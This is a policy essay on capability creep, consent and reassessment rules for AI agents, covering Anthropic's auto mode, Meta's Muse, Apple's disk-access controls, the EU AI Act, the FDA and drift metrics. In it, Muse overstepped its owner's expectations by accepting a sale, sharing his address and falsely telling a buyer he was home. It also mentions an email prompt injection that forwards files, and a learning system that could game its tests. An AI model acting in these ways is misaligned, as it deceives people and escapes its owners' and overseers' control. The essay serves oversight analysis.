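If users see a default as a recommendation, they may have a good reason to keep it. A developer who knows that Anthropic has tested both modes may sensibly defer to its judgement. She has then made a decision, although an observer can't tell her from someone who never opened the settings. The quality of her decision also depends on the quality of the advice. In its announcement, Anthropic gives both the benefits and the 11% failure rate, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who saw only a brief notice might not know any of this.

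Defenders of auto mode can also point out that every product has to start in some mode, and that nobody had chosen manual approval either. That is a fair defence of auto mode as the default for new customers, but a weaker one for existing customers, who had built their habits around a tool that stopped to ask for approval. Users who dislike manual approval also find out within minutes, because the prompts keep interrupting them, while those who would dislike auto mode may not find out until Claude does something they would have refused.

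Continued use after a notice is somewhat better evidence of agreement than a default alone, provided that the person saw the notice and could easily refuse. Auto mode is easy to refuse, because a user can reject it and keep everything else. When the only way to refuse a change is to cancel a subscription, continued use mostly shows that the user still finds the product worth having. Even when refusing is easy, continued use doesn't show that people who never read the notice agreed to the change.

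Anthropic could measure the difference by randomly showing some users the notice and others the one-time question, with neither answer selected in advance. If 80% of the first group were still in auto mode a month later but only 60% of the second group had chosen it, roughly 20% of users would be in a mode they would not have chosen if asked. The company could also publish how many people switched back after opening the notice.

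### When an employer decides for its staff

Garner Health, a customer named in Anthropic's announcement, used an administrator setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An administrator is more likely than an individual user to give informed and specific agreement, because reviewing such changes is part of the job. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for everyone or keep a different default.

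But the administrator agrees on behalf of the company, not each employee. For many purposes that is enough. The company owns the code and pays for most of the damage if Claude deletes it, and employers routinely choose their staff's tools, such as databases, without needing each engineer's consent.

She has a stronger claim to a say when the risk falls on her. Suppose Claude deletes a live table during a session under her name. Under manual approval, her manager could reasonably ask why she clicked "yes". In auto mode, her manager may ask the same question even though she never saw the command. An employer that switches the default should therefore tell staff and decide in advance who answers for actions nobody approved. Asking each of the 550 for consent would accomplish less, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

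### The buyer outside Matt Robb's house

Some of the people an agent affects never see a prompt or a notice. The Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a case from late September 2026. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day Muse had accepted a buyer's offer and given him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the deal.

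Robb later learned that the cause was an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. According to KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an updated version of the report, he had included his pickup address in a template for replying to buyers. So Robb had freely given Muse permission to use the address. But his agreement was not informed, because he thought the agent would check with him before it accepted an offer or told anyone where he lived, and it was not specific, because "always" was too broad.

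Robb could revoke it only in part. He disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knew the address. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that a user can cut off an agent's access to a credit card account, but there is "no taking back" the purchase history it has already seen.

The incident also suggests why evidence from Claude Code may not apply to other apps. Giving a buyer an address is a normal part of a sale, so a check for destructive actions could easily let it through. It was a mistake only because Robb hadn't agreed to the sale. On another item, Muse seemingly suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged.

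The buyer had agreed to even less than Robb. He presumably thought he was bargaining with a person, and he received a false message that this person was home. If Muse had identified itself as software, he could have asked for Robb's own confirmation before setting out.

People who merely write to an agent's owner are in a similar position. When an agent reads someone's inbox, it also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that", as Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add to Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts. Meta says that Muse learns from public information and from what its users choose to share, and that this stays secure for each user, but what a user shares may include other people's messages.

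Getting consent from everyone who has sent the agent's owner an email would be impossible, and people have long shown letters to others without asking the sender. A provider can still limit what the agent does with other people's information. For example, it could let the agent read a friend's message to find the time of a dinner but stop it from storing the friend's health problems or repeating them to a third person.

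### Apple's new questions about disk access

The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson replied that users had to turn on both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, an Apple setting that lets an app read almost everything on a Mac. Aten said he had turned on neither.

On 2 October, soon after Aten's column, Apple said it would require "very explicit user action" to grant Full Disk Access. Macs already require apps to get the user's consent before they open certain files, as Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains, but Full Disk Access largely bypasses that protection. Apple warned that the risks of such access would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous.

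In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac*, Voorhees agreed that agents were a concern but found the plan vague. He also rejected Apple's suggestion that Full Disk Access exists for backup software. On his Mac, he had granted it to many other kinds of app, including a football game.

The controls arrived in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the steps for adding an app:

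1. The Mac offers "Choose Folders" as the default button, which limits the app to the folders that the user selects.
2. A user who wants to give full access clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. She then clicks a separate red "OK" button for each type of data that the app could reach.
4. Only now can she click "Turn On Full Disk Access", after which she enters her password and confirms again.

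As a request for consent, this is much better than a single switch, because the user learns which kinds of data are at stake and can grant part of what the app requests. Apple has also set defaults that steer people towards narrower access. People may still learn to click through a row of red buttons without reading, but most users will see these screens only when they add an app, not dozens of times a day.

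The design gives users less help deciding what an app needs. Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that an app can't specify to the system which folders it needs or detect which ones the user has chosen. Apple advises users who are unsure to contact the developer. Users also can't give an app read-only access to files, which would be a sensible limit for an agent that only answers questions about documents.

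*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users can also make an app ask each time it needs access. That gives them repeated chances to reconsider, but an agent that asks often could cause the same fatigue that led Anthropic to drop its prompts. A new indicator appears whenever one app uses system-level control over another. Some early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, and one found it "super annoying" for apps that already had permission.

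Apple applies the new screens only to new requests, so existing permissions stay in force. Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September won't have to choose folders or confirm each type of data, even if the agent has become far more capable since. Yet Apple's reason for the change, that the same access becomes riskier as agents improve, applies to existing users as much as to new ones.

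## When a changed system must be assessed again

Apple left older disk permissions in force, no matter how capable the agents holding them had become. European law is stricter for some AI systems. After a large enough change, the original assessment no longer counts and the provider must repeat it. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough, and companies make most of those decisions themselves.

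### The definition in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. These are mainly AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

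Article 3(23) of the act defines a *substantial modification*. As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains, it is a change after release that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

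Under the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. *Recital 128*, in the act's preamble, lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

Planned changes do not require a new assessment. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, states this for systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a provider documents that its hiring tool will learn from each month's applications, and that the provider will withdraw any update that makes error rates for men and women differ by more than two percentage points. The provider can then update the tool every month without a new assessment, as long as the tool stays within that limit.

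This exemption is sensible because someone has considered the total change in advance, which doesn't happen with capability creep. But it also gives providers a reason to foresee as much as possible. A plan that said only "the model will improve" would authorise almost anything if an assessor accepted it. CERRE notes that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, so how well the exemption protects people depends on those limits.

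A working group of companies preparing for the act complains in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the definition is vague. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it lists in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It was still preparing them in June 2026, and no published version has been found.

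The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

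Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Under the AI Act's preamble, a "significant" change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027, improve it in small steps for years, and never carry out a first assessment, as long as no single step counted as significant.

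### Four changes to a hiring tool

CERRE applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Later, the retailer also uses it to decide which employees to promote, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, because the system has a new purpose, new kinds of data and a new function.

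Real updates usually change less than that. CERRE describes four smaller variants and leaves all of them open.

| Change | Who makes it | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks applicants for every job at the company | Retailer | The assessment covered only entry-level jobs | The tool still ranks outside applicants, using the same functions |
| The tool learns from the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Its accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind as before |
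| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor's own settings page allows it |
| A newer general-purpose model runs inside the tool | Vendor | The accuracy of its predictions changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for it |

The case for a fresh assessment is strongest for the newer model, because it could change every ranking the tool produces. If the vendor's first assessment covered "future versions of the underlying model" without testing them, treating the change as foreseen would defeat the purpose of the rule.

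Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Those duties would be harsh for a personnel manager who only changed the cut-off for applicants on the settings page. But if her change doesn't count as a substantial modification, nobody has to check whether the new cut-off treats applicants fairly. The vendor could avoid both outcomes by testing the whole range of settings in its first assessment and blocking any combination that fails.

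The vendor may not learn what the retailer has changed. CERRE finds that the act does not directly require a customer to tell the original provider about a modification.

Testing makes the boundary even less clear. Companies often send an updated version to a random share of users and compare its results with the current version's. The act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE thinks such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, though the new version ranks applicants in both cases.

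Repeated small changes are the hardest to catch. If the retailer adjusts the weights and retrains the tool every year, each change could be routine even if the tool selects quite different people after five years. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office, which is drafting the guidelines, consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. It presents the check as a backstop whose benefits should be weighed against the extra work for companies. The check is more important than that implies, because without it a provider could comply with the rule at every step and still end up with a system that no one has assessed in its current form.

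### A hospital where no single system changes enough

In CERRE's second case, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk from surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

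The vendor of System A then retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C were tested with the scores System A produced before the update.

Suppose A used to rate 30% of elderly patients as high-risk and now rates only 20% that way. The 10% who are no longer rated high-risk will get C's looser alarm settings. If C's vendor chose those settings for patients the old version of A rated safe, C may now raise some alarms too late because A was improved, even though nobody changed C.

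The definition covers a change to *an* AI system, but the danger here comes from the connection between two. CERRE asks how to divide responsibility between the vendors and whoever combines their products, but doesn't answer the question. The hospital seems best placed to notice the problem because only it can see all four systems. It could require A's vendor to announce each update, and could run old patient records through the whole chain before switching to the new version. Small hospitals may lack the staff for this, so there is reason to make the vendors share the work.

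### The assistant that nobody assessed

CERRE's third case concerns a general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot that a company licenses for all its employees. A business that uses one to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's purpose, even if the software is the same.

The answer is less clear when staff gradually move into such a use. Personnel officers might start by asking the assistant to summarise CVs and later ask it to compare candidates, but still rank the candidates themselves. University lecturers might use it to write exam questions and model answers, then grade by hand. If these uses counted, many employers and universities would become providers of high-risk systems without having decided to. If they didn't, an assistant could influence thousands of hiring decisions without the checks that apply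 to a purpose-built tool.

CERRE then supposes that the assistant's provider adds planning and the ability to use other software. Connected to a company's files and calendars, the assistant might sort applicants as one step in a broader task, such as "fill the vacancy in accounts". The employer never chose to use it for hiring, and the provider never sold it for that purpose. CERRE doubts that the act's rule on changed purposes fits a system whose purpose emerges from its own actions, because the rule assumes that a person made a choice.

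The rule on substantial modification fits general assistants no better, because it compares a changed system with the one first assessed. A hiring tool has an initial conformity assessment that records its purpose and how well it worked. A general assistant that isn't sold for high-risk uses has no such document, so a regulator has no approved version to measure its new abilities against. The assistant can therefore gain far more capability than a hiring tool does without undergoing a substantial modification in the legal sense.

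The Commission may partly close this gap by treating more assistants as high-risk from the start. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* says that a provider will be taken to intend high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. Such a provider would need a first assessment, which could then be a baseline for later versions. But assessing a system for every use its advertising might cover would be a huge task, and many providers would probably rewrite the advertising instead.

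### Rules for the underlying models

The act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal questions to providers three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The company's duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model, according to *Downstream Modification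 of GPAIMs* (2025) by the law firm Orrick. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵.

Few customers will reach that figure, and the amount of computing a modification takes is a poor guide to how it changes the system in use. Connecting a model to a bank account, for example, takes no training. Abraham and Bucknall object that the threshold is mainly about further training and misses many changes to the rest of a deployed system. The threshold also doesn't apply to the original provider. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so OpenAI could retrain a model many times without legally creating a new one.

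The more relevant trigger for original providers is in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risk write a report for the AI Office explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think this explanation no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If they plan such a change themselves, they must update the report before releasing the changed model. They must also send a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

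The six-month rule helps against creep because it doesn't depend on the size of any single update. A provider that made one improvement a month, each seemingly too small to report, would still report all six to the AI Office together. But the report goes to officials rather than users and covers large-scale dangers, so it may never include the fact that an assistant can now send email on its own.

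### Who decides in California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define how much change is substantial. Instead, each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report.

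The companies therefore set their own thresholds, which they must publish and follow. This has some advantages over a fixed number in a statute, which could be out of date within a year. But a developer can legally choose vague criteria, and two developers could treat the same update differently. California could keep the flexibility and reduce the vagueness by requiring each framework to include examples of past updates that did and did not meet its threshold.

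From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The duty to report an incident doesn't depend on how large anyone judges the last update to be, but it applies only after something has gone wrong.

### Company triggers and the GPT-4.1 dispute

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies in their audit document substantial new safety tests for major releases, but the companies decide what counts as a major release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, also covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. This provision works only if OpenAI runs some tests on every update to find out whether an increase is significant.

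Anthropic's October 2024 policy was better suited to gradual change. It required a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, or when six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the rule shows that a company can require reassessment based on accumulated improvements and still release updates frequently.

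A dispute about these judgements arose in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its main models. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. Yet the company was advertising large improvements. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, against 33.2% for GPT-4o. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems argued that the model introduced no new ways for users to interact with it and was no more intelligent than o3, a stronger model that OpenAI already offered.

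OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the strongest model it sold, while a business switching from GPT-4o would compare it with GPT-4o. OpenAI's comparison is reasonable for the most extreme dangers, because a weaker model adds little to what criminals can already do with a stronger one. It's much less helpful to the business, whose software would now run on a model that was far better at programming and had whatever permissions the business had given the old one. The business needed a report on the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even if the new model made the world no more dangerous overall.

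### Two ways to set the trigger

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability.** The provider must repeat the full safety evaluation if a change moves scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or introduces a new dangerous ability.
- **Drift.** The provider must update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far, even under the same model name.
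- **Component.** The provider must log and disclose, within a set time, any change to parts such as system prompts, filters, routing or access to tools.

The Future Society would instead sort updates by type. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, it recommends a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms. It recommends a simplified assessment or none for minor improvements and changes to developer tools, and policies that encourage safety improvements. The proposal draws on the Code of Practice, which doesn't require a provider to repeat the full assessment for a model safely derived from one it has already assessed.

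The two schemes would treat some familiar updates very differently.

| Update | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | The Future Society's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant starts sending routine email without approval | Disclosure, if the system prompt or tool access changed | Full assessment, if it counts as a new feature |
| GPT-4o becomes more flattering | Updated documentation, if the test prompts reveal it | Little or none, if the provider expects a minor improvement |
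| Google's Gemini app arrives on iPhones | Probably nothing | Full assessment |
| A new filter blocks many more requests | Disclosure, and a full evaluation if refusals change significantly | Encouragement |

The Future Society's scheme is simpler, since a provider can usually classify an update before testing it. But it depends on the provider's expectations, which were wrong about GPT-4o. Abraham and Bucknall's triggers are based on measured behaviour, so they have a better chance of catching unexpected changes. They also seem more proportionate for the iPhone app, which gave more people access to Gemini without necessarily changing what it could do.

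Neither scheme is specific enough about delegated authority. An app could stop asking for approval without any change to its tools, system prompt or test scores. CERRE's proposed list of changes for the EU guidelines is better on this point because it includes changes to human oversight as well as to models, tools and safeguards. Adding approval steps to Abraham and Bucknall's list of components would cover this case with almost no extra work.

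### Cost, gaming and delayed fixes

Judging by The Future Society's own figures, its scheme would require about one comprehensive assessment per company per month. About 61% of the 143 updates it studied were of types that would require one, which is roughly 87 updates across five companies in 16 months. OpenAI could probably afford this, but a small provider with the same number of updates might not be able to.

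A CERRE paper warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the series it appeared in, although CERRE says the views are the author's alone. The warning is reasonable in any case, because a provider that faces a new assessment for every update may leave a known fault in place. EU product rules already reduce the burden by letting companies skip tests of anything the modification didn't affect. A provider that changed only a payment tool, for example, shouldn't have to retest the model's chemistry capabilities.

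Providers can also design updates to stay below a threshold. A company can train a model to behave well on the test prompts while its behavior changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall propose changing the tests regularly and giving secret tests to trusted outsiders, but accept that this will only reduce the problem. Splitting an update is even easier. If a five-point gain on a benchmark triggers a new assessment, a company can release a 12-point improvement in three steps of four points. Under The Future Society's scheme, a company could label a new feature as a minor improvement. Regulators could discourage this by checking a random sample of labels and requiring a full assessment wherever a label was wrong.

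Safety fixes need different treatment because waiting can be more dangerous than releasing them untested. Suppose attackers discover that a hidden sentence in an email makes an assistant forward its owner's files. The provider writes a filter that stops the attack but also changes many of the assistant's refusals. Under Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger, the filter could require a full evaluation, even though it makes the assistant safer. If the provider had to complete a two-week evaluation before releasing the filter, the attacks would continue in the meantime.

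A better rule would let the provider release the filter at once, log it the same day and complete the evaluation afterwards. The exemption should cover only the fix. Otherwise, a provider could add a new payment tool to the same update and avoid an assessment of both.

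## Comparing today's system with the one that was approved

Splitting an update into small steps avoids a new assessment only if the company uses a *rolling comparison*, checking each version against the one just before it. In a *fixed comparison*, the company checks each version against the one the regulator assessed, so the steps add up and eventually trigger a new assessment. The approved version remains the starting point until somebody knowingly accepts a newer one.

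### Eight updates of 8%

Suppose an assistant's score on a set of office tasks rises by 8% with each of eight updates. The gains compound, so after n updates the score is 1.08ⁿ times the original.

| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the approved version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
| 4 | 8% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 47% |
| 6 | 8% | 59% |
| 7 | 8% | 71% |
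| 8 | 8% | 85% |

A rule that requires a review when a single update adds 10% would never apply. A rule that requires one when the total gain exceeds 25% applies at the third update, and again at the sixth if the reviewer accepts that version and starts counting from there. Splitting each update in half would not delay the review, because the provider would release sixteen updates of about 3.9% each and pass 25% at the sixth, when the assistant is as capable as it was at the third update in the table.

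A fixed comparison takes more work, because somebody has to keep the approved version, or at least its test answers, after the provider retires it. The test must also be hard enough to measure later improvements. If the approved version scores 60 out of 100, no later version can score 85% higher, so testers will eventually need a harder test. They can run that test on the approved version only if they still have it.

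### How many decisions have changed

An overall score can stay flat while a system starts making different decisions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed AI systems, define a drift statistic for such changes:

D(t, t+1) = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here x is a request of the kind the system normally receives, and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering, declining, referring it to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different outcomes for the same request. Testers estimate D by giving both versions the same set of requests and calculating the share for which the outcomes differ.

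Suppose testers give an email assistant 1,000 requests, and for each one it either sends a reply or asks its owner first. Each of eight updates changes the outcome for 20 requests, so D is 2% every time. If each update moves 20 new requests from "ask" to "send", the assistant ends up sending 160 replies that it used to ask about, and D between the first and last versions is 16%. If every second update reverses the one before it, D between the first and last versions is zero. The eight successive figures are the same in both cases, and they only set an upper limit on the total:

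D(0, n) ≤ D(0, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(n−1, n)

Testers therefore also need D(0, n), the comparison with the approved version. Abbas and colleagues define the statistic only for consecutive versions, but they recommend testing every update on a persistent set of requests. Anyone who keeps the approved version's outcomes on that set can calculate D(0, n) with almost no extra work.

Abbas and colleagues note that the statistic misses changes in what an answer says if the system still chooses to answer, so they would pair it with a check of correctness. The statistic also counts a move from "ask" to "send" the same as a move from "send" to "ask", so anyone tracking delegated authority should count the two separately. Because AI systems are partly random, testers should first compare the approved version with itself. If two runs of that version disagree on 3% of requests, a D of 2% between versions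 is little evidence that the system has changed.

### What American device makers have to compare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a fixed comparison for many medical devices. A manufacturer can get such a device cleared by showing, in a "510(k)" application, that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if it later makes a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

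Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer should compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version every time it changes the software. If the cumulative effect of small changes crosses the threshold for a new clearance, it should apply for one. Otherwise it only needs to document the change. When it applies, it should also describe earlier changes that didn't need clearance by themselves, if they are of a kind that a first application would cover.

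The FDA's threshold covers improvements as well as harm, so a manufacturer can't avoid a review by calling a change beneficial. The provider of an email assistant might be able to do so under European consumer law. Changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity usually need no new clearance, so manufacturers can fix security holes quickly. The manufacturer decides which changes cross the threshold, but FDA investigators can demand its records.

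AI devices that retrain often could need one clearance after another, so the FDA lets manufacturers get future changes authorised in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

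The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, with pass marks set beforehand. The label should warn users that updates may alter the device's performance, and the FDA recommends describing the changes made so far. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally can no longer legally sell the device.

A manufacturer that uses an earlier device as the basis for a new 510(k) must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The changed version can serve as a basis only after the FDA has cleared it in another application. The FDA doesn't intend to review the planned changes again, but it asks for a summary so that it understands the current device.

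Little is known about how well these rules work. The FDA's guidance explains the procedures but gives no figures on how often manufacturers found that small changes had added up to enough to require a new FDA review, or how often they missed this. An independent reviewer could find out by comparing the current software in a random sample of devices with the last cleared version and counting how many devices should have gone back for review.

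The rules have also been contentious. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), manufacturers claimed that the FDA's 2011 draft on device changes would multiply the number of applications, and Congress forced the agency to withdraw it in 2012. Plans for future changes seem to have wider support. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. This suggests that regulators consider the plans workable, but it isn't evidence that they protect patients.

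When a medical device uses generative AI, its manufacturer may not control how it changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such a device may change because an outside company has updated the underlying model. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). If it does, officials will know less about a device when they approve it, so comparing later versions with the approved one will matter more.

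### A record for an email assistant

Neither a score nor D is enough for an assistant that keeps gaining permissions. Consider a fictional email assistant that at first only drafts messages for its owner to approve. Its provider keeps a record with four measures and applies these rules:

- **Notice** falls due when the capability score is more than 25% above the version the user last accepted.
- **Renewed consent** falls due before the assistant can reach a new account or take a new kind of action without approval. Until the user agrees, the old limits stay.
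- **Reassessment** falls due when the score is more than 50% above the last assessed version, or when people review less than half the share of actions they reviewed then.

An action counts as reviewed only if a person opened the full details before it took effect. The figures for reviewed actions are averages across all users. The other columns describe a user who agrees to every request.

| Update | Capability score | Actions allowed without approval | Accounts reachable | Share of actions reviewed | What falls due |
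|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 100 | 0 | 1 | 90% | |
| 1. Better drafts | 108 | 0 | 1 | 88% | Log entry |
| 2. Better summaries | 117 | 0 | 1 | 84% | Log entry |
| 3. Reads attachments | 126 | 0 | 1 | 79% | Notice |
| 4. Connects to calendar | 136 | 0 | 2 | 74% | Renewed consent |
| 5. Sends routine replies | 147 | 1 | 2 | 41% | Renewed consent, reassessment |
| 6. Accepts invitations | 159 | 2 | 2 | 33% | Renewed consent |
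| 7. Better planning | 171 | 2 | 2 | 30% | Log entry |
| 8. Pays small bills | 185 | 3 | 3 | 18% | Renewed consent, reassessment |

The review rate falls from 90% to 74% over the first four updates because users have started to click without reading, although the assistant still needs approval for everything. The record shows this kind of delegation creep even though no setting has changed. The provider can measure the review rate only in a trial or after release, so the reassessment at the fifth update may come a few weeks late.

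If the provider applied the same thresholds to one update at a time, it would still make the four requests for consent, but it would never send a capability notice or carry out a reassessment. The largest single drop in reviewing, from 74% to 41%, is just under half.

But four separate requests can also produce creep, so each request should compare today's assistant with both the first version the user accepted and the last. A later request could begin: "When you signed up, this assistant wrote drafts for you to send. It now answers routine email and accepts invitations by itself. This update would also let it pay small bills."

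The provider should keep the record because it knows the settings and can run the tests. It should also send each new row to the user and the assessor, so that it can't rewrite an old one unnoticed. A business customer should record when it accepted each version.

Ferrario and Hatherley extend their stroke example to show why those dates matter. Four days after an update, a hospital doctor who hasn't heard about it follows the system's advice, and the patient gets worse. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can prove that the doctor knew what had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore want the hospital to acknowledge each disclosure, although this proves only that somebody received the information, not that the doctor on duty understood it.

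### Systems that learn while people use them

Some future systems may have no separate updates to record. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Programmers sometimes push back when CodeBot refuses a request, often for legitimate reasons. CodeBot could gradually learn to refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it or decided to loosen its rules.

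When a system changes continuously, comparing it with its most recent version is almost useless, because the two hardly differ. Comparing it with the approved version still works if testers do so at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release. Suppose CodeBot refuses 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests when it is approved, and the rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point a day. Comparing each day with the day before would show almost no change, but a limit of two points below the approved rate would trigger a reassessment after about three weeks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits of this kind, along with logs of what the system has learned.

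It also warns that a system tested constantly might learn to pass the tests instead of behaving safely. Testers could reduce that risk by running the tests on a frozen copy and discarding it afterwards.

Comparison is harder if each customer's copy learns different things. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that there could then be at least as many models as users, and that monitoring each one could invade people's privacy. A provider could test a random sample of copies and give users a tool to test their own. The sample would reveal a general trend but could miss a single copy that has gone badly wrong.

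According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale in January 2026. But some products were already changing almost continuously. Wilf-Townsend reports that the coding company Cursor updated one of its models several times a day.

Abbas and colleagues suggest a design that would keep updates separate. The system first stores new information in a memory that people can correct or delete, and its developers change the weights only occasionally, after testing. The provider could then add a row to the record for each weight change and check the effect of the memories on a fixed schedule.

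### Who may reset the comparison

If a provider could declare each release the new approved version, each release would be compared only with the one before it, not with the version originally approved. The approved version should therefore change only when whoever gave the original approval accepts a new one, not because people keep using the system. A user can accept a new version for herself, an administrator for a company, and an assessor for the purposes of an assessment. An assessor who finds the bill-paying feature safe has not agreed on the user's behalf to connect her bank account.

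The thresholds in the example are arbitrary, and real ones would need better justification. Since providers gain from loose limits, Abbas and colleagues want regulators, independent third parties or the people who bear the risk to help set the thresholds. They also want the provider to publish its reasons for them.

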